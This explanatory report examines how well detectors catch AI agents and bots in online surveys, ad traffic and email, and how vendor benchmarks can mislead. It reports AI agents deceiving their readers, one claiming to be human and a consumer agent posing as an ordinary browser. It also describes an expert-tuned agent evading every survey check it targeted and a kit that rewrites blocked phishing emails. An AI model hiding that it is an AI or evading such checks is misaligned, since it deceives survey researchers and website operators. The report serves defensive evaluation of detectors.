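Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. In 2022, Webb and Tangney judged that fewer than 3% of the responses in an MTurk sample came from humans. Litman and colleagues later used surveys from 2018 to 2023 to study MTurk accounts with a record of poor data. They showed these respondents pictures of objects whose names differ between American and Indian English, such as an eggplant (brinjal in India), and 96% gave the Indian name. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the team also invited suspected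 bots to video interviews and found people who often spoke little English. A comprehension test can easily flag such people as bots.

Researchers made a similar correction after suggesting, based on response times, that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that their markers could not establish this, though they still consider such studies vulnerable.

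### Conjointly's search for bots

In March 2026, the market research company Conjointly looked for agents among participants from its own suppliers. Gasior (2026), in *We went looking for survey bots. Here's what we found*, describes a survey of 200 Americans, which used tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI models. One task was a modified visual illusion in which the line that usually only looks longer really is longer. AI models fail it 94% of the time, and people pass it 93% of the time.

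Gasior used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each respondent was a bot, with starting assumptions (priors) of 5% to 25% for the share of bots. The choice matters a great deal for any single task. For someone who fails the illusion:

- with a prior of 5%, the odds are 5/95 × 0.94/0.07 ≈ 0.71, a probability of 41%;
- with a prior of 25%, they are 25/75 × 0.94/0.07 ≈ 4.5, a probability of 82%.

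Combining several tasks should reduce this dependence, but only if they provide separate evidence. An inattentive person is likely to fail more than one task, so multiplying the odds as if the tasks were independent would overstate the chance that this person is a bot.

Across all the tasks, 8 to 16 respondents (4 to 8% of the sample) had a probability above 50% of being an agent. Gasior thinks most were people. Many had rushed through the survey, whereas agents that process screenshots tend to be slow. The flagged respondents also used a wide variety of devices, which would be unusual for an organised bot operation. Conjointly's existing checks had caught all the commercial agents the company tried, so an agent in the sample would have had to be fairly sophisticated.

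After excluding the fast respondents, Gasior puts the share of possible bots at no more than 2 to 3%, but the published counts leave 4 suspects (2%) under the lowest prior and 10 (5%) under the highest. The estimate also leaves out any agent that could solve the tasks, and Gasior expects the tasks to stop working as models improve. The 200 respondents had already passed Conjointly's usual quality checks, which removed another 109, so the estimate doesn't cover everyone who tried to take part.

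### People who use AI for their answers

AI assistance seems to be much more common than autonomous agents, at least in surveys with written answers. In experiments with 250 participants in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, SOUPS 2026). In the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

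Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents 4 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%. In other Prolific groups, the method flagged 2% in a longer survey and nobody in a survey that asked participants not to use AI, but neither difference was statistically significant. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used AI, so they couldn't calculate a detection rate or a false positive rate. Applying the correction to their results would require guessing both. On MTurk, some people may have reported using AI because they were clicking at random.

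Earlier estimates vary with the task and the method. Xu and Malkin list the following:

| Earlier work | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 33–46% of MTurk workers | Classifier and keystrokes in a summarising task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 34% of survey participants | Participants' own reports |
| Stafford and colleagues | About 21% of focus group participants | Similarity between texts |
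| Rilla and colleagues | Up to 45% of participants | Copying or pasting, an upper limit |

Self-reports probably miss people who don't want to admit using AI, and copying and pasting can have innocent explanations. The estimates' agreement on around one third is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and most of that evidence comes from tasks that involve a lot of writing.

Xu and Malkin believe that no agents took part in their own surveys, because browser agents were not yet widely available and nothing in the recorded behaviour suggested them. That seems reasonable for summer 2025, but the same method could miss agents now. In February 2026, they ran three agents through the survey 270 times. Gemini refused in all 90 of its runs. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, which the method could detect, but Claude's entered text without any paste or keyboard events. Asking about AI use was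 more effective, as the agent reported being an AI or having used one in 61 of the 63 completed surveys. Agents might not report this if a user told them to lie, and Westwood's agent had always claimed to be human.

Any of these estimates could also change with the payment on offer. Gasior warns that people have more reason to cheat in expensive surveys of experts and specialists than in ordinary consumer surveys. Researchers at Columbia University and UIUC have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, to measure how payments and bonuses affect the use of bots and AI models in surveys. It is due to end on 31 December 2026.

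## Who runs the tests and what they sell

Many published detection rates come from companies that sell the detector, including Prolific and CloudResearch, which both chose the agents in their own tests. A seller can publish a true figure that still misleads buyers, because whoever runs the test chooses the agents, the threshold, the human participants and the settings of any rival products, then decides whether to publish the result. Critics who report that detection has failed make similar choices, and they often have something to sell too.

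### How a true figure can mislead

Suppose a company compares its detector with an identical one from a rival. At a low threshold, each catches 98% of agents and wrongly flags 25% of people. At a high threshold, each catches 60% of agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of people. The company sets its own detector to the low threshold and leaves the rival's at its default, the high one. It can truthfully report that its product caught 98% of agents while the rival's caught 60%. Only the false positive rates would reveal the difference in settings, and a benchmark without human participants can't measure them.

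The source of the test agents can matter just as much. If a company tests existing tools on agents that have already got past them, the tools will do badly even if they catch most agents in circulation. The choice of human participants also affects the false positive rate, since a tester who recruits office colleagues will include few people who use screen readers, old phones or privacy software.

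A company can also run several tests and publish the best one. If a detector's true detection rate is 80% and each test uses 50 independent sessions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points, and the best of five tests will average about 86%. If sellers publish comparisons only when their own product wins, every published comparison will favor the seller that ran it, however good the products are.

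All of this can happen without bad faith, because engineers know how to get the best out of their own product and may leave a rival's on its default settings.

### Three benchmarks that the tester won

Roundtable sells a detector called Proof of Human, which analyses visitors' typing, mouse movements and devices. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, by Roundtable's co-founders, compares Proof of Human with four rivals. Three kinds of bot each carried out five tasks, such as filling in a survey or writing a product review, ten times, for a total of 150 sessions per detector. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Proof of Human came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, with products from Fingerprint and Cloudflare last.

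Only 50 of the 150 sessions came from AI agents. The rest came from simple scripts and from tools that take control of a person's real browser. Proof of Human caught about 130 sessions overall, so its detection rate for AI agents could be anywhere from about 60%, if all 20 or so misses were agents, to 100%, if none were.

The choice of tasks may also have helped the top three products. Roundtable attributes the ranking to the fact that these products analyse behaviour, while the bottom two rely mainly on the device and network. But all five tasks involve typing or clicking, which gives a behavioural detector much more to analyse than a program that only copies pages would. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that such scraping made up 70.9% of malicious bot traffic on sites protected by the security company DataDome.

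Roundtable itself acknowledges the most important gaps. It did not measure how often each product flagged people, and it ran bots in their default configurations rather than adapting them to evade a particular detector. One of its scoring choices favoured a rival, hCaptcha, which shows a puzzle when it flags a visitor as suspicious. Roundtable counted a bot as caught unless it solved the puzzle. Many agents refused to try, although most could solve the puzzles easily when they did, so the company describes hCaptcha's score as an upper bound.

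In October 2026, Roundtable published a second benchmark, in which its own product scored 99% and the runner-up 69.4%. The company again did not measure how often the products mistook people for AI agents. Different thresholds alone could produce this roughly 30-point gap, since they caused a 38-point difference between the two otherwise identical detectors in the invented example.

Resemble AI, a company better known for detecting synthetic media, reported an even wider gap the same month when it launched a detector called RAD-S1. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's test on agents built to hide their automation. Six widely used tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of them, while RAD-S1 caught at least 98.8%. Resemble AI named the six tools and broke the results down by evasion technique, but it did not name the agents or publish the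 number of sessions or a false positive rate.

RAD-S1 may be much better at detecting AI agents, since it is a behavioural detector built for that purpose and most older tools predate them. But without a list of the agents tested, outsiders can't tell whether the company chose ones it already knew the other tools would miss. The missing false positive rate matters even more to a buyer. Rijo reports that RAD-S1 is free for sites with up to a million sessions. If 1% of a million sessions come from agents, a detection rate of 98.8% produces 9,880 correct flags. A false positive rate of 1% would add 9,900 false flags, while a rate of 0.1% would add 990.

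### Different scores for reCAPTCHA v3

Many people have tested reCAPTCHA v3, Google's background scoring system, which makes it a useful check on all this. Roundtable had tried it before the benchmark. Its *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* states that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents in real browsers, and uses OpenAI's Operator as the example. Other testers got very different results.

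| Tester | Automated visitors | Result for reCAPTCHA v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, of Prolific | Five AI agents | Caught 96%, wrongly flagged 7% of people |
| Ousat and colleagues | Paid solving services | Stopped 77% on average |
| Roundtable, first benchmark | Scripts, browser tools and AI agents | Caught between 33% and 87% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent | Let all three through |
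| Martherus and colleagues | Operator | Failed to detect it |
| Roundtable, earlier article | Operator | Failed to detect it |

The threshold probably explains part of the spread. Gordon flagged everyone who scored below 0.9 out of 1, so a session had to look very human to pass. That would catch many agents that a more lenient website lets in, but it would also flag more humans by mistake. Different thresholds could explain why ChatGPT Agent passed in Fayolle and colleagues' study while Gordon's test caught nearly all the sessions from a group of agents that included OpenAI's.

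The visitors differed too. Solving services don't supply the browser and account signals that v3 also checks. But OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome ran on ordinary computers with genuine connections, so they already had some of those signals. The tests also took place at different times, and Google can change its scoring at any point.

Commercial interest explains the spread poorly. Prolific sells a competing check, yet it published the highest score in the table. Roundtable, which also sells a competing check, reported that v3 missed Operator, but Martherus and colleagues found the same and had no detector to promote. The only false positive rate in the table also comes from a competitor, so a buyer who discarded all competitors' results would lose it.

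### The case against Workado

Regulators have occasionally checked whether the evidence supports an advertised accuracy. Workado, an American company, sold an AI-text detector advertised as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had trained it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and had put it online for anyone to use. They tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results.

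Workado advertised the 98.3% figure for academic text, although it promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of AI-written texts. These numbers were available in the same published results as the 98.3%. Workado also named Bard, Claude and GPT-4 in its advertisements, but the students had trained the model only on ChatGPT text.

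The regulator then simplified the numbers in its own way. When it announced the case, the FTC gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the detection rate. If half of the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the false positive rate f follows from:

(0.532 + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.745, so f ≈ 4%

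A coin flip would wrongly flag 50% of human texts. The detector wrongly flagged far fewer, but it still fell far short of 98.3% and would probably miss almost half of the AI text.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The order, which became final in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well any AI detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that this evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and that Workado must post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. Timeliness could matter a lot for detectors, because even a good test on AI models from 2023 is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on those from 2026. The order applies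 only to Workado. It lasts 20 years in most circumstances, and each violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

Workado's $49 monthly subscription also included suggested rewrites of flagged passages, and the company advertised that the tool could produce "undetectable AI content". In one advertisement, it said the detector would flag human writing that "sounds robotic". A company that sells both detection and rewriting can profit from a false flag, because the worried writer may pay to have the passage rewritten.

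### Who audits advertising filters

Advertisers don't want to pay for ads that only bots see, so they buy filters from verification companies such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). "Pre-bid" filters try to recognise bots before the automated auction for an ad slot, and "post-bid" filters remove bot views from the bill afterwards. The Media Rating Council, an industry body, accredits these products after annual audits by accounting firms. The company seeking accreditation pays for the audit, which can cost millions of dollars, according to Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (March 2025).

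Adalytics, which analyses advertising data for large brands, obtained years of records from three harmless bots that crawl the web for purposes such as research and security, and checked which ads they had received. Every visit came from a bot, so any visit that a filter labelled as human was a mistake. An IAS tool labelled 17% of visits from openly declared bots as valid human traffic, compared with 77% of visits from bots that did not declare themselves. Its detection rates were therefore 83% and 23%.

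Even here, the scoring rule could affect the detection rate. When a bot called URLScan visited a Swiss news site in 2022, the page called the IAS tool 57 times, and the tool classified the visitor as a bot 40 times and as human 17 times. A tester could reasonably have counted the visit as caught or as missed. The records also contain no human visitors, so, like the Roundtable benchmark, they can't provide a false positive rate.

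DoubleVerify objected strongly. In DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report*, the company reviewed 115 examples from the audit:

- 62 contained no sign that DoubleVerify had been measuring the ad;
- 10 were too old for its records;
- in the other 43, it had identified the bot after the ad appeared and removed the view from the billable count.

DoubleVerify also points out that over 90% of the examples involve URLScan, which does not declare itself as a bot, and that pre-bid filtering was not in use for the 2024 examples. These are serious objections to using the examples as evidence against DoubleVerify, but they do not address the measurement of the tool made by IAS, a competitor.

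DoubleVerify reports that its pre-bid filter cuts the share of ads viewed by known bots from less than 1% to less than 0.03%, and that a second filter catches virtually all the rest afterwards. But if the company uses the second filter to count what the first one missed, it can't count bots that get past both. This could matter a lot for disguised bots, though it may hardly matter for bots on a public list, which anyone can recognise.

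A federal judge ruled in April 2026 that DoubleVerify could proceed with its defamation and false advertising claims against Adalytics, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. The ruling does not settle who is right. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report* reports Adalytics's argument that it examined only pre-bid services and never assessed any product's overall effectiveness. The Media Rating Council has sided against Adalytics on the method. According to MediaPost, the council believes the industry has good reasons for filtering bots after ads appear rather than before.

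Neutral parties are hard to find in this argument. The Media Rating Council accredits DoubleVerify and IAS, so the audit also reflects on the council's work. DoubleVerify says that Adalytics publishes its reports to sell its services, and Adalytics does sell audits. By September 2026, the advertising exchange BidSwitch was offering them to its supply partners (Rijo, 2026, *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*). Verification companies also earn money from pre-bid filtering whether or not it works, because buyers pay for it as part of the price of each ad, according to three buyers who spoke to AdExchanger.

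### Sellers who gain when detection fails

A company with a new product benefits if buyers believe that their existing protection has failed. Resemble AI promoted RAD-S1 with the line "Existing tools meant to stop AI agents miss nearly all of them." not-bot, which promotes cryptographic proof of identity as an alternative to detection, tells website owners that CAPTCHAs are "already compromised". hCaptcha (2026), however, describes its own CAPTCHAs as highly effective against bots and agents. The history of CAPTCHAs supports doubts about puzzles, but it doesn't show that every other kind of detector has failed, or that proof of identity would stop a verified person from handing the session to an agent.

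DataDome sells bot protection, so it also benefits from alarming results. It sent ten automated test visitors to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through, according to Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. Many of those sites may be badly protected, but some owners have little reason to stop a bot from reading a public page and may reserve their checks for logins and payments.

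A seller's conflict of interest is a good reason to want an independent test, but it doesn't show that the seller's figure is wrong. Sellers also often have by far the best data. DataDome analysed trillions of requests from more than 75,000 customer sites over a year, whereas Fayolle and colleagues had 40 human visits from two machines. Only DoubleVerify could look up what its filter had done with the 43 ads. An academic who wants to measure a false positive rate of 0.01% needs tens of thousands of genuine sessions, which few universities have.

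Large samples don't remove the need for known answers, however. Fortune (2026) notes that detection systems count only the automated traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern. DataDome reports that malicious bot traffic grew by 124% in a year, compared with 13.2% for human traffic, but a bot count can also rise because the detector improves. If a detector that caught 40% of bots starts to catch 60%, its count rises by half even if bot traffic stays the same.

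Independent measurements can supply figures that a seller leaves out. DataDome advertises a false positive rate below 0.01%. AIMultiple, which compares business software, measured a block rate of only 16.0% across 92 websites that use DataDome. Both figures can be true, because a cautious system can wrongly block very few people while letting most bots in. The block rate isn't a clean detection rate, since it may also reflect how customers configured the product or decisions to admit certain bots.

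Some sellers offer money instead of more evidence. Bradley writes that Prolific refunds customers twice the cost of any response they find came from an AI agent. The promise gives Prolific a reason to keep agents out, but it costs little if few are found, because Prolific pays nothing for agents that nobody detects. Its bot check flags 0.04% of submissions, so even if every flag led to a refund at the average price, the cost would be 2 × 0.04% = 0.08% of what customers pay for responses.

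## When detection keeps working

Email providers have filtered spam for more than two decades, and email is still usable even though some people make a living by getting past the filters. Detection can evidently last under some conditions. Defenders can retrain a detector when adversaries change their methods, and many adversaries barely try to hide. Even a detector that misses most agents may be good enough if a ban costs an agent more than it can expect to earn before being banned.

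### Spam filters

Gmail, which has more than 2.5 billion users, blocks over 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024). Google published the same figure in 2022 and 2023.

Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, says the filters keep up by examining the sender's network address and domain, checking whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and learning from what users do. When someone marks a message as spam, Google gets a new labeled example of what spammers are sending that day. The updated filter then protects every other user, so a few early complaints can disrupt a campaign aimed at millions of people. Google also pools information across its products. Its head of trust and safety told Ramírez (2026), in *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*, that her team looks for signals from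 one product that can be used in another.

By late 2024, Google had also trained a language model on spam and phishing. Wen reports that the model blocked 20% more spam and reviewed 1,000 times more user reports each day. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier, although Wen expected a second wave as attackers adjusted.

The 99.9% figure needs some care. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, puts the number of blocked emails at nearly 15 billion a day. If those are 99.9% of the total, the number that get through is:

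15 billion × 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 15 million a day

That is about one per user every five or six months. Google doesn't explain in any of its three articles how it counts the spam it misses. The figure is also an average over all unwanted email, most of which is probably crude. If carefully targeted attacks made up 0.05% of the total, Gmail could miss all of them and still report catching more than 99.9%.

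Spammers keep sending spam despite filtering. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam and counted over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments, 15% more than the year before. Someone also has to keep the filters running. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) describes a Saturday in January when an overload disrupted spam checking for almost five hours, and Gmail put warnings on messages it had not scanned.

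Attackers and defenders now both use AI. Udinmwen's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (2026) reports on a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and rewrites the ones they block. But Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) notes that attackers who use AI often leave new traces that help defenders.

The history of spam is good evidence that a detection service can last for decades, but it doesn't show that any particular detector can. Gmail's 99.9% detection rates in 2022 and 2024 came from different filters, and Google would have had little reason to keep retraining them if the old ones still worked. A buyer who wants Gmail's durability therefore has to pay for updates, and a test on the day of purchase is weak evidence of how good those updates will be.

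### Signals outside the attacker's control

Facebook provides a better example of a signal that was hard to evade. In *Deep Entity Classification* (2021), Xu, Goossen and colleagues describe a system that judges an account largely by the people, groups and devices connected to it. An attacker can easily control how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many its friends send. The system uses more than 20,000 features of this kind.

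During a month of checks by human reviewers, the share of flagged accounts that were abusive never fell below 97%. Before the system launched, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours. Xu and colleagues had run the system for more than two years and report no such cases since its launch.

Reviewers also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts each day, which allowed Facebook to estimate how many abusive accounts all its detectors had missed. Abusive accounts made up an average of 3.8% of the total, compared with an estimated 5.2% without the new system:

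(5.2 − 3.8) / 5.2 ≈ 27% fewer

This is much stronger evidence than a test on a few chosen agents, although Facebook was assessing its own product and the best fakes may also have fooled the reviewers.

The same study shows how much a detection rate can depend on adversaries making little effort. With the threshold set for 95% precision, the system caught 98.1% of abusive accounts in a sample of all accounts, but only 50% among accounts that had already got past Facebook's earlier checks.

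### Most adversaries know little about the detector

The seven-platform survey study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested this more directly. Independent experts built six agents to complete a survey without seeing it or knowing which tests it contained, and the tests caught all six every time. A seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that, after repeated refinement, got past all four tests the expert tried to beat. The expert left out a fifth, reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaking terms of service.

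Knowledge of the tests therefore lowered the detection rate from 100% to 0%. But the undetected agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 per run on a survey that paid $1, so the researchers argue that nobody would use such an agent to earn money. Its running cost would have to fall by 84% to break even, which is not an unusual drop for AI models over a few years.

Ordinary agents are already much cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Three used free models on the researchers' own computer, so their only cost beyond the hardware was electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey.

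Each of the nine agents had at least one check that caught it in all 40 runs, but no single check caught all nine. For example, the free agents always followed a particular hidden instruction, while those from Perplexity and OpenAI always tried to paste text. Rilla and colleagues did not adapt the agents to the checks, so the results describe adversaries who use a cheap agent without modifying it. For now, only an expensive agent evades detection, but that may not last.

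### When an account costs more than it earns

A detector can deter people even if it misses most of what they do. Suppose that each survey carries a chance d of a permanent ban, that these chances are independent, and that the platform doesn't pay for the survey on which it catches the agent. The chance that an account completes exactly k surveys before the ban is (1 − d)ᵏ × d, and the average number completed is:

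(1 − d) / d

An account that costs $30 to set up and earns $2 per survey completes an average of 19 surveys when d is 5%. It earns $38, for a profit of $8. When d is 10%, it completes an average of 9, earns $18 and loses $12. The table repeats the calculation for an account that costs $1.

| Chance of a ban per survey | Surveys completed | Profit, $30 account | Profit, $1 account |
|---|---|---|---|
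| 5% | 19 | $8 | $37 |
| 10% | 9 | −$12 | $17 |
| 50% | 1 | −$28 | $1 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −$29 | −$0.14 |

If a survey pays v and an account costs c, the adversary breaks even when the detection rate d = v / (v + c). That is about 6% for the $30 account and 67% for the $1 account. The cost of a new identity can therefore matter more than the quality of the detector. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which studies markets where AI agents trade with one another, similarly says that reputation may not deter misconduct by anyone who can cheaply start again under a new name.

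On many websites, $1 overestimates the cost of verifying a fake account. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that services sell throwaway phone numbers for account verification, typically for less than 30 cents each. The figures come from a study in *Science* that tracked prices for a year. According to the University of Cambridge, verifying a fake account is almost as cheap in the US and UK as in Russia, but much more expensive in Japan and Australia because of SIM card prices and photo ID rules.

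Running costs also reduce the profit. An account attempts an average of 1/d surveys, including the last one, so at d = 5% its operator pays for 20 runs on average. The cheapest paid agent in the test by Rilla and colleagues would reduce the $8 profit to $7.20, while the most expensive would turn it into a loss of about $28.

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, including that a single flag gets an account banned. If a platform instead bans an account only after its third flag, and each survey has a 10% chance of a flag, the account completes an average of 3 × 9 = 27 surveys. The $30 account then makes a $24 profit instead of losing $12.

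The assumption of independence matters even more, because a detector probably gives similar results for the same agent from run to run. An agent that the detector always misses could continue indefinitely.

A strict ban policy also harms honest participants, whose risk of a mistaken ban builds up over many surveys, as a student's risk of a false accusation does over many essays. At 0.04% per survey, the risk of a mistaken ban reaches about 8% after 200 surveys.

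### The survey industry's argument

Survey companies use a version of this argument to explain why they expect few agents. Gordon argues that fraud is profitable only at scale and that good platforms allow one account per person, limit the supply of surveys and ban anyone they catch. Denison (2025), in *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*, adds that Prolific lets a participant take only one study at a time and may refuse to pay for very fast responses. An agent on Prolific would therefore earn no more than a person. Building one that could evade the company's checks would take weeks or months, and each test would risk a ban. A banned owner would need new documents and a place from a waitlist that admits 13% of applicants.

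Verasight requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier, compares participants' details with public records and limits how many surveys they can take. Its *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) concludes that there would be "no upside" to deploying a sophisticated agent.

These measures probably make large-scale fraud unprofitable on the stricter platforms, which is consistent with the low rates of suspected agents there. The argument is weaker for genuine participants who already have accounts. They have no set-up costs, and although an agent earns no more than they would, it saves them the work. Their main deterrent is the risk of losing future earnings. Development costs also matter less if one skilled person builds an agent and sells it to many others, or if free software is good enough.

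An adversary who wants influence may not care about payment. If a poll of 1,500 people splits 765 to 735, adding 31 fake responses to the smaller side would reverse the result. At $6.23 per run, these would cost about $193. If the pollster invites one panel member in ten, the adversary would need about 310 accounts, which would cost $9,300 at $30 each. The total is less than $10,000, which a political campaign or a government could easily afford.

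This calculation is optimistic for the adversary, who would have to prepare for an unseen survey and pass identity checks 310 times. But limits on the number of surveys per person would hardly matter to someone who needs only one response from each account. Some buyers in the wider market for fake accounts seem to have political motives. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) reports that the *Science* study examined prices before 61 national elections and found that they rose.

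### Checking identity, devices and origin

Some defences could still work if agents behaved exactly like people, because they don't depend on a difference in behaviour. The simplest is to rely on a long account history, though this doesn't show who is using the account today. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a market in ready-made accounts, including TikTok accounts that sellers advertise as having passed China's real-name checks. Relying on history also puts newcomers at a disadvantage and requires a company to keep records of its users' activity.

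Denison explains that Prolific's identity checks require new participants to show an identity document and record a live video selfie. The company later asks for another selfie without warning and gives participants one hour to comply. A successful check is good evidence that a person who matched the document was present at that moment.

Prolific's supplier reports that its video check wrongly accepts only one attempt in 10,000, but the check is partly a deepfake detector, so better face-swapping software could make it less reliable. It also can't show who answers the survey afterwards. Someone who rents out an account can stay available for the selfies, and a participant who hands surveys to an agent can take the selfie in person. The checks also reduce honest people's privacy and exclude anyone without suitable documents. A participant who misses the one-hour deadline, perhaps because of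 a job, has to repeat more than 50 onboarding checks.

Device attestation checks the hardware instead of the person. A chip in a phone or computer holds a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. When a website requests it, the chip signs a statement that the device is genuine and, in some systems, that nobody has altered its software. This could expose an agent that runs on a cloud server and pretends to be a phone, but not one that works inside an ordinary browser on its owner's laptop. An operator with enough money could also buy hundreds of real phones. Attestation can lock out people with old devices or unusual operating systems, and it gives manufacturers some control over who can use a website. A badly designed system would also let sites track a device from one visit to the next.

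Cryptographic signatures can identify agents whose developers are willing to have them recognised. The developer publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the private key, normally the developer's service. It doesn't show that the agent's user is honest, and anyone who steals the key can sign requests as the agent.

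Without such a check, anyone can claim to be a well-known agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week under the name of a popular consumer agent, all to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying stolen passwords. The security company Cequence, which supplied the figures, counted about two-thirds as many visits from genuine agents across five industries that week. If the real agent signed all its requests, the marketplace could have rejected the impostor immediately.

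Signatures don't help detect an agent that doesn't identify itself as one. Pogorelec also describes a genuine consumer agent that presented itself to a telecoms company as an ordinary desktop browser. Its traffic stood out only when many visits were compared after a new browser version came out. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the update, but about 98% of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all the browsers together.

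If websites refused every unsigned agent, developers would have a reason to hide theirs, and people who run free agents on their own computers might have no company to vouch for them. Websites could also learn which AI service each visitor uses.

In content provenance, a camera or editing program signs a record of where an image, recording or document came from and how it has changed, and attaches that record to the file. A valid record shows that nobody has altered the file since the last signature, but not that the content is true, since a camera can take a genuine photograph of a fake image on a screen. A missing record proves very little while most genuine files have none. If people began to distrust every unsigned file, witnesses with old phones would lose credibility. A detailed record could also reveal the identity or location of someone who needs to stay anonymous.

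Email shows both the value and the limits of this approach. After Google began requiring some form of sender authentication in 2022, the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%. Google introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in 2024, and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. But Kaspersky found scammers using OpenAI's team invitations to send spam from genuine OpenAI addresses. Checking the origin of these messages would not have stopped them, because OpenAI's systems did send them.

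### What makes detection last

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes Facebook's contest with spammers as a cycle of four phases. An attack runs until Facebook notices it, then continues while Facebook prepares a response. The response works until the attackers notice it, and keeps working while they look for a way round it. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

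Signals that are hard to change lengthen the last phase. Facebook's spammers could easily reword their messages, but when Facebook began using network addresses to detect them, they had to route their traffic through hijacked computers and proxies around the world. A default browser setting, by contrast, is very easy to change.

Repeated encounters give the defender more chances to catch an account and more data to compare. They also make a fake account less valuable, since it may be caught before its owner recovers the money spent on it. But 50 encounters help little if the agent passes the same test each time. The seven-platform study recommends varying the tests, which makes each encounter more of a new risk for the agent. A university that receives one essay, or an employee who takes one video call from a stranger, doesn't get these repeated chances.

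Fast feedback to the defender can matter more than accuracy. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rates apply to those users, acting today produces 20 false positives, while waiting produces 1,000 and allows another day of damage.

Spam filters can learn from their users, who usually recognise spam and report it. Most detectors of AI agents lack this advantage. A researcher who receives a sensible survey answer from an agent, for example, has no reason to complain, so the survey company never learns that an agent wrote it. The company can train its detector on agents it builds itself, but those may not resemble the ones that got through.

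A defender's response works for longer when the adversary gets feedback slowly. Facebook sometimes hid a suspected phishing account's messages from everyone except the account itself. *“In vivo” spam filtering*, an early paper on the arms race with spammers, also suggested concealing the defender's methods. Survey companies can similarly slow feedback by delaying their verdicts.

Secrecy has a price, however. A person whom a hidden system wrongly flags may not know that there is anything to appeal against.

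## How to test detection so that the result bears on the future

To learn how well a detector will work against future agents, a tester can freeze it and try it on agents released later, or pay capable people to try to beat it. A good test does both, also runs the detector on a varied sample of people, and is repeated regularly.

### A test in six steps

1. Fix the detector. The tester records its version and threshold before the test, and the seller changes neither until the end. This prevents the seller from choosing whichever threshold happens to look best on the test data.
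2. Sample varied people. They should include newcomers, people with old phones and people who use screen readers or privacy software. A sample of experienced participants with ordinary browsers makes the false positive rate look too low.
3. Hold out whole families of agents. Agents that share a model, a harness or an automation tool belong to one family, and no family in the test should appear in the training data. Otherwise the detector gets credit for recognising relatives of agents it already knows.
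4. Include agents released after the developer finished the detector. This removes the benefit of hindsight, which remains if the held-out families are old ones.
5. Let an independent team adapt an agent within a stated budget. Without this step, the result is only a static rate and assumes that nobody reacts to the detector.
6. Repeat the test on a schedule, with new agents each time. This guards against relying on an old result, and against a seller that has trained on the previous test.

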